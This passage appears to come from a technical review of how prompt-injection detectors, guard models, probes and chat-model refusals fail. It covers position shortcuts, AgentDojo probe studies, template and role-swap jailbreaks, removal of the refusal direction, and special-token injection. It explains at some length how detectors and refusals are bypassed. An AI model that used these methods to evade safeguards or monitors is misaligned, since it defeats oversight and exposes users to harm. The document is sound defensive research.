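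In the hidden-filler experiment, the six guards caught 48% of harmful samples in long texts and 70% when only the sample was visible. This suggests that difficulty reading long texts accounts for roughly 22 points of the misses. The guards missed the remaining 30% of samples even without surrounding text, though some of those may have been wrongly labelled. *HaloGuard 1.0* reviews its own guard's misses and attributes most of them to mislabelled test prompts, but its developers have an interest in that conclusion.

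Disguised intent produces much larger failures of judgement. *AgentHazard* (2026) tests guards on harmful jobs that are split into harmless-looking steps for AI agents that operate a computer. No guard flagged more than 5% of the first steps, which may reveal little on their own. But even with all the steps joined together, the best guard, Llama Guard 3, flagged only 27% of the jobs. Three versions of Qwen3Guard flagged between 15% and 17%, although the largest had 13 times as many parameters as the smallest. These similar results suggest that the guards were limited mainly by their training examples rather than their size.

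Ghorbanpour and Fraser found a milder version of the same problem. In prompts of the same length with the same share of harmful sentences, Llama 3 recognised open abuse, which often contains obvious words, more reliably than implied abuse, which depends on what the sentence means.

Making a guard stricter would catch more disguised requests but also block more harmless ones. In tests by Lek and colleagues, WildGuard wrongly flagged 23% of harmless prompts that contained alarming words, such as "kill" in a question about how to kill a mosquito. Llama Guard 3 flagged only 5% of them, but its average F1 was lower on collections that mixed harmful and harmless text.

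Even perfect judgement of harm would not catch a harmlessly worded prompt injection, such as the line hidden in a CV.

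## Do injection detectors learn the attack or its usual position?

Prompt injection detectors can learn both the attack and its usual position, and ordinary tests often don't show which one a detector relies on. Developers train a detector on examples with and without an injection, and it learns whatever distinguishes the two groups. That may be the injected instruction itself, its usual position, its formatting or the amount of text around it. A detector that relies on position can miss an injection placed elsewhere and flag harmless text where injections usually appear.

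### Shortcuts that pass a test

Researchers use the term shortcut learning for cases where a detector learns an attack's usual position instead of the attack itself. Suppose a team trains a detector on 1,000 documents, half of which end with an injected command. The detector could learn to flag commands that the user never asked for, or to flag any document whose last sentence is a command. Both rules fit the examples equally well. Because training rewards only correct labels, it doesn't favour the first rule, which is harder to learn.

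Teams usually test a detector on examples held back from training. If they pick these at random from a dataset where every injection is in the last sentence and no harmless email ends with an instruction, a detector that simply flags emails ending with an instruction will get them all right. The same detector would miss an injection in the first sentence and flag a harmless email that ends with "Please reply by Friday". To find out whether a detector learned this rule or learned to recognize injections, the team has to test it on examples where the two would give different answers.

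A detector can also learn to recognise which collection an example came from. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) combines 105,000 prompts from 17 collections, of which six contain only attacks and five only harmless prompts. A classifier that recognises each collection's style could label every prompt in those 11 correctly without learning to detect attacks. The study therefore also trains on all but one collection and tests on the one left out. This test can still miss a pattern that all the collections share, such as putting the injection at the end.

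### Training with the injection in one place

In *Can Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Be Detected and Removed?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025; not the *LongGuard* team) directly tested whether detectors learn a position. They inserted instructions into short passages from SQuAD, a question-answering collection. One set of detectors was trained on injections only at the start of documents, another only in the middle and a third only at the end. They then tested each detector at all three positions and recorded its worst result across several styles of attack.

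The detectors did well at the position they had trained on and much worse at the others. The drop was largest for those trained on injections at the head or tail of a document. Training on the middle generalised better, perhaps because an injection there has ordinary text on both sides, so the detector can't rely only on a document's opening or closing words. The researchers didn't test that explanation. Despite the better results from training on the middle, they concluded that a robust detector needs training examples at every position.

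They also tested two released detectors, Meta's Prompt Guard and one from the security company ProtectAI. The third detector they tested was their own, built on the small language model DeBERTa and trained with injections at all three positions. The table shows the share of injected documents each detector caught in a second collection, TriviaQA. A fake completion imitates a finished answer before giving the new instruction.

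| Detector | Attack | Head | Middle | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard | Plain instruction | 78% | 89% | 69% |
| Prompt Guard | Fake completion | 40% | 86% | 71% |
| ProtectAI | Plain instruction | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| ProtectAI | Told to ignore earlier instructions | 44% | 29% | 23% |
| DeBERTa, trained on all positions | Plain instruction | 98% | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| DeBERTa, trained on all positions | Fake completion | 92% | 99.9% | 99.9% |

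Prompt Guard detected all five styles of attack tested best when they were in the middle of the text. Many guards in *LongGuard* did worst there, although those texts were far longer and the guards were screening for harmful content. Prompt Guard caught the fewest plain instructions at the end of the text, which Chen and colleagues describe as the most effective position for an attacker. ProtectAI's detector depended mainly on vocabulary and caught almost no attacks that lacked a phrase about ignoring instructions.

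The DeBERTa detector scored high, but it had partly learned what an ordinary SQuAD passage looks like. After training on SQuAD passages, it flagged none of the clean ones in the test, yet it flagged 12% of clean TriviaQA documents, which are less fluent.

Training on every position doesn't guarantee equal performance at each one. Chen and colleagues trained another model to find the injected instruction and cut it out, placing every training instruction at the head, in the middle and at the tail. In tests on fake completions, it removed 98% of the instructions at the tail, 62% at the head and 42% in the middle. A detector built from the same base model, Qwen2-1.5B, judged each sentence separately and deleted the suspicious ones. It removed between 97% and 98% of the instructions at every position. Because this detector receives one sentence at a time, it can't use the sentence's position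 in the document as a shortcut.

Another approach is to insert the training injections at random points, as *Defending against Indirect Prompt Injection by Instruction Detection* (2025) does. Its detector reached 99.6% accuracy on familiar kinds of document and 96.9% on unfamiliar ones. Both figures are averages over random positions, so the detector could still perform poorly at a particular position.

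### When the moment gives the attack away

An AI agent is a language model that calls tools, for example to open a file or pay a bill, and reads what they return. An injection may arrive in any of those tool outputs, so its position can also mean when it arrives in the conversation. If injections always arrive at a similar stage of the training conversations, a detector can learn to recognize that stage instead of the attack.

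Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, examined this problem in linear probes. A linear probe is a very simple classifier that reads a model's internal state. It multiplies each number in the state by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability:

P(injection) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*w*·*h* + *b*)))

Here *h* is the internal state at the last token before the agent's reply, *w* is the list of weights and *b* is a constant. A probe adds little computation because the agent has already computed *h*. Companies can therefore use one as a first filter to send suspicious tool outputs to a slower second check.

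The researchers used AgentDojo, a test environment that simulates a bank, an office workspace, the messaging service Slack and a travel-booking service. They collected about 23,000 runs for each of six open models with 8 to 31 billion parameters. They defined a moment as any point just before the agent acts. In standard training and testing of such probes, the positive examples are moments when the agent has just read injected text, and the negative examples are the other moments in the same attacked runs. The negative examples therefore come earlier or later in the conversation and usually follow a shorter tool output.

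To test how well those differences alone predict an injection, Kale and Vishwanath trained a classifier on seven numbers. Four described the position in the conversation, such as the step number and the count of messages so far. Three gave the lengths of the prompt, the latest tool output and all the tool outputs together. The classifier had no access to the text or to the agent's internal state, yet it reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 in applications it had trained on and 0.91 to 0.96 in new ones. The probes scored between 0.97 and 1.00. With only the four position numbers, the classifier reached 0.80 to 0.86.

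A near-perfect score on this test therefore doesn't show that a probe has detected any injections. It doesn't show that the probe used position and length either, so the researchers built harder cases. In one of AgentDojo's tasks, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, and the bill file contains an injected request to send money elsewhere. The attack is in a formatted block, addressed to the agent and signed with the user's name. Kale and Vishwanath kept the task and the moment the same and changed only the text in that slot:

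- The clean twin contains the bill without any injected text.
- The look-alike has the same formatted block, but with a harmless notice about a meeting.
- The harmless instruction is a plain sentence for a human reader, such as a reminder to bring a laptop to a workshop.
- The plain-text attack makes the attacker's request without the formatting.

A good probe should flag only the original attack and the last of these. The table gives the median share flagged across the six models, using a probability threshold of 0.5. "Matched" refers to the researchers' improved training data, explained below.

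| Test case | Standard probe, familiar applications | Matched, familiar applications | Standard probe, new applications | Matched, new applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twin | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Look-alike | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Harmless instruction | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |
| Plain-text attack | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |

The standard probes flagged 80% of clean twins, which contained no injection. They had still learned something about the attack, because their median AUROC for attacks against clean twins was 0.87. For example, if a probe gives an attack 0.99 and its clean twin 0.90, it ranks them correctly but still flags the twin.

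### Adding the missing harmless examples

The improved training data contains matched negatives, which are harmless examples that resemble the attacks in everything except the injected request. For each formatted attack, Kale and Vishwanath added its clean counterpart and a harmless look-alike. They also added every other moment of the clean runs and plain-text versions of the attacks. With these additions, neither the stage of the conversation nor the formatting could predict the label on its own.

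They then added each ingredient separately to find out which shortcut it removed. These are the median results in familiar applications:

| Added to the standard training data | Clean twins flagged | Look-alikes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57% | 96% |
| Clean moments from other points in the conversation | 45% | 94% |
| Clean twins | 22% | 89% |
| Look-alikes | 37% | 12% |
| Clean twins and look-alikes | 16% | 9% |

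The first row starts at 57% instead of 80% because these tests used a different linear classifier, which reduced false alarms even on the old data. The second and third rows added the same number of clean moments, but those that matched the attacks helped much more. Adding only twins did little about the formatting shortcut, and with only look-alikes added, the probe still flagged many twins, so it needed both.

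The improvement carried over only partly to other formats. When the researchers put harmless notices after two other openings that AgentDojo's attacks use, the improved probe flagged 49% of them in familiar applications, compared with 11% of the look-alikes in the format it was trained on. Its training data had included those two openings only in attacks. The researchers suggest adding look-alikes in every format to the training data.

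In new applications, the improved probe kept its low false-alarm rate but caught only 58% of plain-text attacks, while the standard probe caught 95%. Part of the problem is the 0.5 threshold. The improved probe ranked plain-text attacks above their clean twins more reliably than the standard probe did (AUROC 0.85 versus 0.78), but all of its scores were lower in new applications, so many attacks fell below the threshold.

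Which probe catches more attacks also depends on how a company sets the threshold. The researchers tested both probes on attacks that had fooled the agent. When the threshold was set to flag 1% of normal tool outputs in the training applications, the improved probe caught 82% of these attacks in new applications and the standard probe caught 80%. When it was set to flag 1% of the new application's normal outputs, the improved probe caught 74% and the standard probe caught 87%. A threshold that strict is higher than most clean twins' scores, so it hides much of the shortcut's effect without removing the shortcut.

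Results in new applications also varied between models. When each probe was allowed to flag 5% of clean twins, the better training data raised detection from 30% to 82% on Gemma-4 and from 78% to 96% on Qwen3-8B. It made no difference on gpt-oss and slightly reduced detection on the two Nemotron models. On Qwen3.5, detection was weak with both probes, at 23% and 31%. The matched negatives clearly reduce false alarms, but they don't reliably improve detection in new applications.

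A filter that reads only the text can learn similar shortcuts. Kale and Vishwanath trained one on word counts from the latest tool output, which gave it no information about how far the conversation had gone. With the standard training data, it still flagged 51% of clean twins and 81% of look-alikes in familiar applications. The clean twins may have triggered it because the same bills and emails always carried an injection in training, so their ordinary words also predicted an attack. With matched negatives, the rates fell to 8% and 4%.

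All of these results come from one benchmark, AgentDojo, which reuses a single attacker account in each application. A detector could therefore recognise the account number in a familiar application, but that can't explain the results in new applications, which share none of those accounts. The study varied when the agent read an injection, not where the injection appeared in a document, and it didn't test attacks designed to fool the probe.

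### A dataset that balances position

Akhi (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, tried to remove the position shortcut when building a dataset. It contains 5,441 synthetic prompts. In 3,433 of them, a developer's task, such as summarising or translating, comes before a document in quotation marks. Akhi inserted one instruction either inside the quoted document or after it, and used both harmful and harmless instructions in both places:

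| Position of the instruction | Malicious | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the quoted document | 1,010 | 858 |
| After the quoted document | 707 | 858 |

A rule that labels every instruction inside the document malicious and every one after it harmless gets 1,868 (1,010 + 858) of the 3,433 right, or 54.4%. Guessing would get about 50%, so position alone is a weak predictor of the label. The dataset also includes harmless prompts with typical attack words, such as a question about how to ignore spaces in a programming language. But the balance covers only two positions, so it doesn't establish that a detector works equally well at the beginning, middle and end of a long document.

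Akhi trained a DeBERTa classifier on this data and scored 100% on a held-out random tenth of the training pool. That test was easy because about 70% of its prompts shared their first 50 characters with a training prompt. For a second test, Akhi withheld encoded instructions, instructions split into pieces, and attacks in other languages from training. Accuracy fell to 75.5%, compared with the 66% that labelling every prompt malicious would have scored.

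Position didn't cause that fall. The classifier caught every malicious instruction of the familiar types, both inside the document and after it. All its misses were among the withheld types, including encoded attacks, of which it caught only 18%. Position may still have affected false alarms, since the classifier passed every harmless instruction after the document but only 79% of those inside it. However, the harmless instructions inside were notes to human readers, while those after it refined the task, so the test can't separate the effect of position from that of content.

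ProtectAI's second detector, ProtectAI v2, scored 93.6% on the same test without any training on Akhi's data, so balancing position did not by itself produce the best detector. ProtectAI v2 scored higher because it caught all 300 encoded attacks, while Akhi's classifier missed about 245, which lowered its accuracy by 20 percentage points. Akhi's classifier did better on malicious instructions in or after a document, catching all of them, while ProtectAI v2 caught about 80%.

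ProtectAI v2's perfect score on encoded attacks may depend on a shortcut. The test contained no harmless encoded text, so a detector that flags anything encoded would have scored 100%. When Akhi tested this with new encodings and included 50 harmless prompts, ProtectAI v2 flagged 88% of the harmless prompts.

Akhi's own classifier learned the same shortcut after Akhi added just 24 encoded and split attacks to its training data. Detection of attacks in the new encodings rose from 23% to 96%, but the share of harmless encoded prompts that the classifier flagged also rose, from 8% to 91%. The training data still had no harmless encoded text, so encoding became a reliable sign of an attack. Kale and Vishwanath's look-alikes address this kind of problem by including the suspicious feature in harmless examples too.

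Which detector does best depends heavily on the test. On a public collection of human-written prompts, Akhi's classifier caught 22% of injections and ProtectAI v2 caught 37%. A detector from the company deepset caught 98%, but it had been trained on other prompts from the same collection. On Akhi's data, the deepset detector flagged every prompt that combined a document with a harmless instruction. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) also found no consistent winner. Detectors built on language models were strongest overall, but a simpler word-based one was competitive on harmless prompts that resemble attacks.

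### Harmless words from the wrong source

A detector can find an instruction at every position and still misjudge it. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested ProtectAI v2 and two sizes of Prompt Guard 2, the successor to the detector that Chen and colleagues had used. One experiment compared instructions with harmful and harmless wording. The harmless ones changed how the model would answer, for instance by making it reply in another language. Biswas presented each instruction alone and inside an ordinary document. The table gives the average probability of an attack, according to each detector:

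| Detector | Harmless wording, alone | Harmless wording, in a document | Harmful wording, alone | Harmful wording, in a document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2, 86 million parameters | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.105 | 0.072 |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22 million parameters | 0.049 | 0.003 | 0.056 | 0.012 |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.523 | 0.070 | 0.226 | 0.086 |

The third column contains real injections, because they are placed in a document to change what the model does for its user. Both versions of Prompt Guard 2 scored them near zero. These low averages don't show how many attacks a detector misses, since a user can also set a very low threshold. Biswas set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts from a standard collection, and the threshold for the larger Prompt Guard 2 was 0.004. In a separate test at that threshold, this detector missed 69% of injections that changed the model's behaviour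 without harmful content, compared with 22% of those that inserted scams or misinformation.

That gap supports Biswas's conclusion that the larger Prompt Guard 2 responds mainly to harmful content. The evidence is weaker for ProtectAI v2, which missed 69% and 65%. The surrounding document affected its detection more. Biswas placed the same harmless-looking instructions within 600 characters of either coherent text or meaningless filler. ProtectAI v2's average score was 0.007 in the coherent text and 0.600 in the filler, so length alone can't explain the low scores.

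Biswas ran the injections on two small Qwen models with no other defence, and a little over 40% succeeded. The injections that the larger Prompt Guard 2 and ProtectAI v2 missed succeeded about as often as the ones these detectors caught.

Biswas always put the injection at the end of the document, but thinks position is unlikely to have a strong effect because the detectors respond to content. Results from Chen and colleagues give reason for caution, since the original Prompt Guard detected between 40% and 86% of fake completions depending on position. It also caught most plain injections, including requests for advertisements, so detectors don't inevitably give near-zero scores to injections with harmless wording.

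Like the line hidden in a CV, these attacks contain nothing harmful in themselves. "Reply only in French" is a reasonable request from a user, but an injection when it comes from a web page the user asked the model to summarise. A detector that receives only the sentence has to give it the same score in both cases, however much it trains on such sentences. If the sentence comes from users 95 times and from web pages five times, the detector can either flag all 100 and raise 95 false alarms, or pass all 100 and miss five injections.

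To do better, a detector has to know who supplied the text and what the user asked for. Kale and Vishwanath's definition of an injection depends on both, since it covers text in a tool output that asks the agent for something the user didn't ask for. Akinrele and Gowda note that language models can make the same mistake as a detector by giving text authority because of its phrasing rather than its source.

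In an application with a fixed layout, an instruction's position may be the only clue to its source, so training a detector to ignore position can discard useful information along with the shortcut. Akhi's dataset gives a malicious instruction the same label inside and outside the quoted document. This discourages a classifier from using position, but can't teach it that a request acceptable from the user is an attack when it appears in a document. A developer can discourage the shortcut and still preserve information about source by varying where injections appear in the training documents and explicitly marking which text came from the user and which from outside.

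## Why can a changed layout weaken refusal when the request stays the same?

Safety training can teach a chat model the same kind of shortcut that detectors learn from badly balanced examples. Developers usually train a model to refuse in one layout, with the request in the user's turn, any image in a fixed place and the refusal in the assistant's turn. The model may then refuse less reliably when the roles or the image's position change.

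A filter that receives only the words of a request can't detect a change in layout, even if that change makes the model refuse less often. Suppose the filter blocks 90% of harmful requests and the model refuses 99% of the rest, so that one harmful request in 1,000 gets a harmful answer. If a new layout cuts the model's refusal rate to 70%, 30 in 1,000 get a harmful answer, but the filter's records don't show the change because it still blocks 90%.

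### Early evidence from chat templates

*Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment* (Lin, Brown and colleagues, 2024) reports that adding one character to the very end of the chat template raised Vicuna's rate of harmful replies from 3% to 100%. The rate barely changed for Llama 2 and Llama 3, and rose by only 11 percentage points for Falcon and 6 for MPT. The researchers traced the effect to the text that usually follows that character in ordinary training data, which made the model more likely to open its reply with a numbered list than with a refusal.

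In *ChatBug*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024) changed the template's markers. When they removed all of them, the share of AdvBench requests that Llama 3 failed to refuse rose from 1.1% to 65.4%. When they used OpenAI's template instead, the share rose only to 1.3%. Llama 3's refusals thus carried over to an unfamiliar template, but mostly not to a prompt without one. Vicuna's refusals carried over less well, and it failed to refuse 52% of requests in OpenAI's template.

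### One request in eight arrangements

Shayegani, Shahariar and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned Roles, Misplaced Images*, tested three vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. They either left the image out or put it in one of three places: its usual position, just before the assistant's turn, or at the start of that turn. They tried each option with the usual roles and with the user and assistant markers swapped, making eight arrangements. The wording of the requests, 520 from AdvBench and 200 from another collection, HarmBench, stayed the same throughout.

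The researchers scored replies in two ways. One counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, and the other used Llama Guard 3 to judge harm. The table averages both methods on AdvBench:

| Model | Text only, usual roles | Image in its usual place, usual roles | Published average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 0.7% | 5.8% | 21.25% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 24.4% | 57.3% | 75.04% |
| Phi-3.5-vision | 6.1% | 1.9% | 47.38% |

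The published average covers seven arrangements, including the normal image prompt in the third column but not the text-only prompt with the usual roles. Without the normal image prompt, the averages would be about 24%, 78% and 55%. For LLaVA, much of the increase came from adding an image while everything was still in its usual place. The image's content mattered less, since a picture of flowers gave averages within seven points of those for a picture of firearms.

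Moving the image and swapping roles could reinforce each other. On Qwen, one image move had a success rate of 6% and a role swap had 8%, but combining them raised the rate to 33%. A reply counted as a success if it contained no refusal phrase.

Not every change weakened refusal. When Shayegani and colleagues swapped the roles in text-only HarmBench prompts, the attack success rate against Qwen fell from 17.5% to 7.0%. It also fell when Llama Guard did the scoring, from 17% to 4%, so the scoring method doesn't explain the drop. The same swap had raised Qwen's rate on AdvBench, and they don't explain the difference.

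Swapped roles also make an attack's success harder to judge, because the model has to write the user's next message, which might be another question rather than a refusal or a harmful answer. In one swapped arrangement, 93% of LLaVA's replies contained no refusal phrase, but Llama Guard classified only 47% as harmful. The published averages combine both counts, so they probably overstate how often the attacker gets something useful.

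Shayegani and colleagues first noticed the weakness while generating artificial conversations. In one example, Llama 3.1 wrote both sides of a conversation that began with a question about cheating on taxes. The model had learned to refuse only in the assistant's role, so it kept refusing in the assistant's turns, but in the user's turns it kept pressing for an answer and accused the assistant of being judgemental.

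### The refusal direction

Researchers can treat a model's internal state at one token as a point in a space with many dimensions. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, located the average point for harmful requests and the average point for harmless ones. The refusal direction is the arrow from the harmless average to the harmful one:

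*r* = average state for harmful requests − average state for harmless requests

"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" compared models' average internal states on harmful and harmless requests, measured at the template tokens after the request. The differences gave a set of candidate directions, from which the paper selected the one that controlled refusal best. In 13 open chat models, removing the component along this direction from the internal state made the models answer harmful requests that they had refused. Adding it made them refuse harmless ones, including a question about the benefits of yoga.

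Shayegani and colleagues calculated a similar arrow at the last token of the prompt and measured how far each changed layout moved a harmful request against it. If *d* is the average movement, the distance is

*c* = −(*d* · *r*) / (*r* · *r*)

A *c* of 0 means no movement towards the harmless average, and a *c* of 1 means movement over the full distance from the harmful average to the harmless one. On Qwen, changing the roles and the image position together raised *c* close to 1 in the middle layers, more than either change did alone.

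The angle of the movement didn't show this difference. Suppose *r* is 8 units long. If a layout moves the state 4 units against *r* and 3 sideways, the movement has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the opposite of *r*, and *c* is 0.5. If a layout moves it 8 units against *r* and 8 sideways, the similarity is lower, at 0.71, but *c* is 1. The distance was also consistent with an exception, in which swapping the roles cut the success of one role-play jailbreak on Qwen from 18% to 1% and *c* fell below its original value in the later layers.

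These measurements don't establish that the movement caused the failures. Shayegani and colleagues calculated *d* only from successful attacks, and the internal states in those cases would be expected to look less like refusals. A changed layout can also end in a different token, which would move the state whatever the request. Measuring how far the same layouts move the internal states of harmless requests would separate that effect. A stronger test would be to restore the lost component and check whether refusals return.

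It is also unclear whether a changed layout stops the model from recognising harm or only from refusing. Shayegani and colleagues conclude that it makes a harmful request look harmless to the model. But research summarised in *Minionese* (2026) found separate directions for harmfulness, at the tokens of the request, and for refusal, at the template tokens that follow. A model can therefore recognise a request as harmful and still not refuse it. Measurements at the last token can't distinguish this from a failure to recognise the harm.

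*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that in several families of open models, the internal signal that separates harmful from harmless text was concentrated in the tokens that open the assistant's turn, which may explain why the layout matters so much there. Swapping the roles replaces those tokens, so the model may begin its reply from a token that carries much less of the signal.

Describing refusal as a single direction is also a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 sets of refusals and found distinct directions, with refusals on safety grounds closer to one another than to refusals over missing abilities or unclear requests. Arditi and colleagues' results also suggest that refusal involves more than one direction. After they removed the direction they had identified from the smallest Llama 2 model, harmful requests succeeded 80% of the time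 without a system prompt, but only 23% of the time with the default one. Something besides that direction was still supporting refusal, and it depended on what came before the request.

More recent evidence suggests that a model's refusals can be more fragile than its other trained preferences. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to three billion parameters, some of them on short moral reflections from the start of training. When they replaced the special token that opens the assistant's turn with the ordinary word "assistant" at test time, resistance to jailbreaks broke down in every model, including those trained on the reflections from the start. The models' choices in moral dilemmas and on questions about a written set of principles barely changed.

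However, the two results come from different kinds of test. A jailbreak counted as a success if any of five written replies was harmful, while the test with moral questions compared the probabilities of fixed answers. Those probabilities could stay in the same order even if the model's written replies changed a lot.

### Training on every arrangement

Shayegani and colleagues tried to remove the dependence on layout by training each model on about 8,000 requests, roughly half of them harmful, in all eight arrangements. The training minimised

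(loss on refusing harmful requests, summed over all layouts) + (loss on answering harmless requests, summed over all layouts)

Without the harmless requests, a model could do well by refusing everything in an unusual layout. The researchers also paired requests with harmful and harmless images at random, so a model could not infer the right response from the image.

The table gives average attack success rates over the same seven arrangements, and accuracy on VQA-V2, a test of questions about images:

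| Model | AdvBench, before and after | HarmBench, before and after | Image questions, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 21.25% → 0% | 31.64% → 0% | 81.5% → 81.7% |
| LLaVA | 75.04% → 2.60% | 74.07% → 5.89% | 67.9% → 63.1% |
| Phi | 47.38% → 2.31% | 49.79% → 5.36% | 62.9% → 71.9% |

LLaVA lost almost five points on image questions, which Shayegani and colleagues call minimal. They don't explain Phi's nine-point gain. For comparison, Jiang and colleagues trained Vicuna on altered templates, which brought its rate of failing to refuse below 6% in every test but lowered its score for general helpfulness from 6.28 to 6.02 out of 10.

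The effect on harmless requests varied. LLaVA refused more of them in all eight arrangements, but never more than 7%. Phi's refusals fell from about 15% to 7% in two swapped arrangements but rose from 2% to 6% for plain text with the usual roles, the arrangement many people would use. The requests were random everyday instructions, so the results provide little evidence about harmless questions that contain alarming words.

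In one result for Phi, the number of remaining failures depends heavily on how they are judged. For ordinary image prompts, replies without a refusal phrase fell from 13 to 3 out of 520, while replies that Llama Guard judged harmful rose from 7 to 18. At least 15 of those 18 must have contained a refusal phrase. Some may have refused and then given harmful details, or Llama Guard may have misjudged them.

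The main limitation is that the researchers tested the models in the same eight layouts they had used for training. The benefit extended to a different collection of requests, HarmBench, but that doesn't show it would extend to a new layout. A model could have learned to handle those eight layouts without learning to ignore layout in general. Training on six layouts and testing on the other two would help show whether it had learned the general rule.

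Covering every layout in training soon becomes impractical. One image with four placement options and two role orders gives eight layouts. Adding a second item, such as an audio clip, with the same four options gives 32, and adding a third gives 128, not counting the different orders of items that share a position.

### Who controls the template?

Most chatbot users can't try any of this, because they send only text and perhaps an image, and the company's server adds the markers. Shayegani and colleagues acknowledge that users of deployed systems usually can't access the full structured prompt. Jiang and colleagues couldn't run their missing-marker test on Gemini or Claude because neither model's API allowed it.

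A service that builds the template on its server is still vulnerable if users can type the markers themselves. A tokeniser reserves a special number for each marker. If it also converts matching characters in a user's message to that number, the user can appear to end one turn and begin another. Willison (2024), in *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*, reports AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's warning that this is equivalent to SQL injection. The service can prevent it by encoding such characters as ordinary text, as one tokeniser in the machine-learning library PyTorch does. A guard model needs the same protection because its software also puts the user's text inside a template.

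Developers who build applications on a hosted model have more control than ordinary users. Anthropic, for example, lets them supply earlier turns for both the user and the assistant. Some models also let them write the start of the assistant's next reply for the model to continue. In Jiang and colleagues' 2024 tests, writing the start of the reply raised the share of requests that Claude 3 failed to refuse from 0.4% to as much as 68%. According to Anthropic's *migration guide*, Claude Fable 5.1 returns an error if a developer tries this, as Claude Fable 5 did, but developers can still write the earlier turns.

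Even if a server stops attackers from forging role markers, they can still imitate the style of another role, and models also infer who is speaking from style. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained linear probes on passages that were identical except for their role markers. When they put a whole conversation inside user markers, the probe still gave the parts that read like a model's private reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning, the same as with the correct markers, and only a 2% probability of being user text. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attack succeeded 2% of the time where the probes measured the least role confusion and 70% of the time where they measured the most.

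Anyone who runs an open-weight model can arrange its input however they like. They can also remove the refusal direction, as Arditi and colleagues did, so training across layouts won't stop a determined attacker. Such training can still protect developers who use the wrong template by mistake. Lin and colleagues found that only four of their eight models came with a paper describing the template used in training, so a developer could easily weaken a model's refusals without knowing it.

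## Can the model's internal state or its answer reveal an attack anywhere?

Adversarial text can sit anywhere in a prompt, but it must change the model's computation to have any effect, and a jailbreak must also produce a harmful answer. A defence can therefore check the model's internal state or its answer without knowing where the attack is. In practice, many of these checks still depend on the attack's position or length, because they read only one token or average a short attack with a long harmless text.

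### Scoring every token with a probe

The linear probes that Kale and Vishwanath studied read the internal state at one token, and partly learned to detect the stage of the conversation instead of the attack. A probe can also score every token, but the detector then has to combine thousands of scores into one verdict. Suppose a harmful request of 20 tokens scores +4 per token and the 9,980 tokens of code around it score −1 each. The average over the whole prompt is −0.99, which looks harmless because the code dilutes the request's score, as it does in perplexity filters. The highest-scoring ten-token window averages +4 wherever the request sits.

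*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of combining the scores. The researchers built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts, then tested them on prompts padded with code to nearly a million tokens. The harmful request came at the start, at the end or just before the last block of code.

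| How the probe combines its scores | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the whole prompt | 99% | 0.5% |
| Average weighted by learned importance | 88% | 0% |
| Highest point of a running average | 2% | 14% |
| Highest ten-token window, weighted by learned importance | 3% | 1% |

The windowed probe's results were close to those of Gemini 2.5 Flash itself. When prompted to judge the same texts, Gemini missed 6% of attacks and flagged 0.7% of harmless texts, at over 10,000 times the probe's cost. Kramár and colleagues report one combined figure for the three placements. If each made up a third of the tests, the probe missed at most about 9% of attacks in its worst placement.

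Wording was a bigger problem than placement. The windowed probe missed 9% of short, plain attack requests, but 42% of those that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as part of a story.

A probe that reads only the last token can detect an attack only if evidence of it has reached that token. Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, trained such a probe on the last layer of five open models. On new examples from the collection used for training, its average AUROC was between 0.87 and 0.99. On other collections, the average was 0.58, not much better than chance.

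A probe's performance also depends on which layers it reads. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested probes on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attempts to jailbreak Anthropic's models. A probe that read every layer missed about 1.4% of the attacks, and probes that read fewer layers did worse.

### Measuring where attention goes

An attention-based detector uses the model's attention weights instead of its internal states. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head calculates its own weights. Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024) found in *Attention Tracker* that some heads attend to the user's instruction in a normal prompt but shift towards the injected instruction during an attack.

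To find those heads, they took 30 harmless sentences and made a second version of each with a simple injection at the end. They kept a head only if its average attention to the user's instruction was higher for the clean sentences by more than four standard deviations of the clean scores plus four of the attacked scores. On Llama 3, only 0.3% of heads passed.

For a new prompt, the detector takes the attention from the last token and calculates, for each chosen head,

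focus = attention to the instruction / (attention to the instruction + attention to the data)

The detector calculates a head's focus by dividing the attention on the instruction by the total attention on the instruction and the data. If the instruction receives 30% of a head's attention and the data 10%, the focus is 0.75. An injection that reverses those shares lowers it to 0.25. The detector averages the focus across heads and flags the prompt if the average is low. On two collections of short prompts, its AUROC was between 0.97 and 1.00 for all five models tested.

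The method does not search for the injection, but it still depends on position because it reads attention only from the last token and uses heads chosen with injections at the end. Eddoubi and colleagues found that attention can understate the influence of a successful prefix, which is a reason to test other placements. The software also has to separate the tokens of the user's instruction from those of outside data.

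Kawasaki and Lee tested Attention Tracker on AgentDojo, where injections sit inside long, structured tool outputs. Its average AUROC fell from 0.97 on short prompts to 0.57, and choosing its attention heads using AgentDojo examples raised it only to 0.62. On one small Qwen model, 42% of heads attended more to the user's instruction during an attack. Attention Tracker discards such heads because it relies on the assumption that attacks always reduce attention to the instruction.

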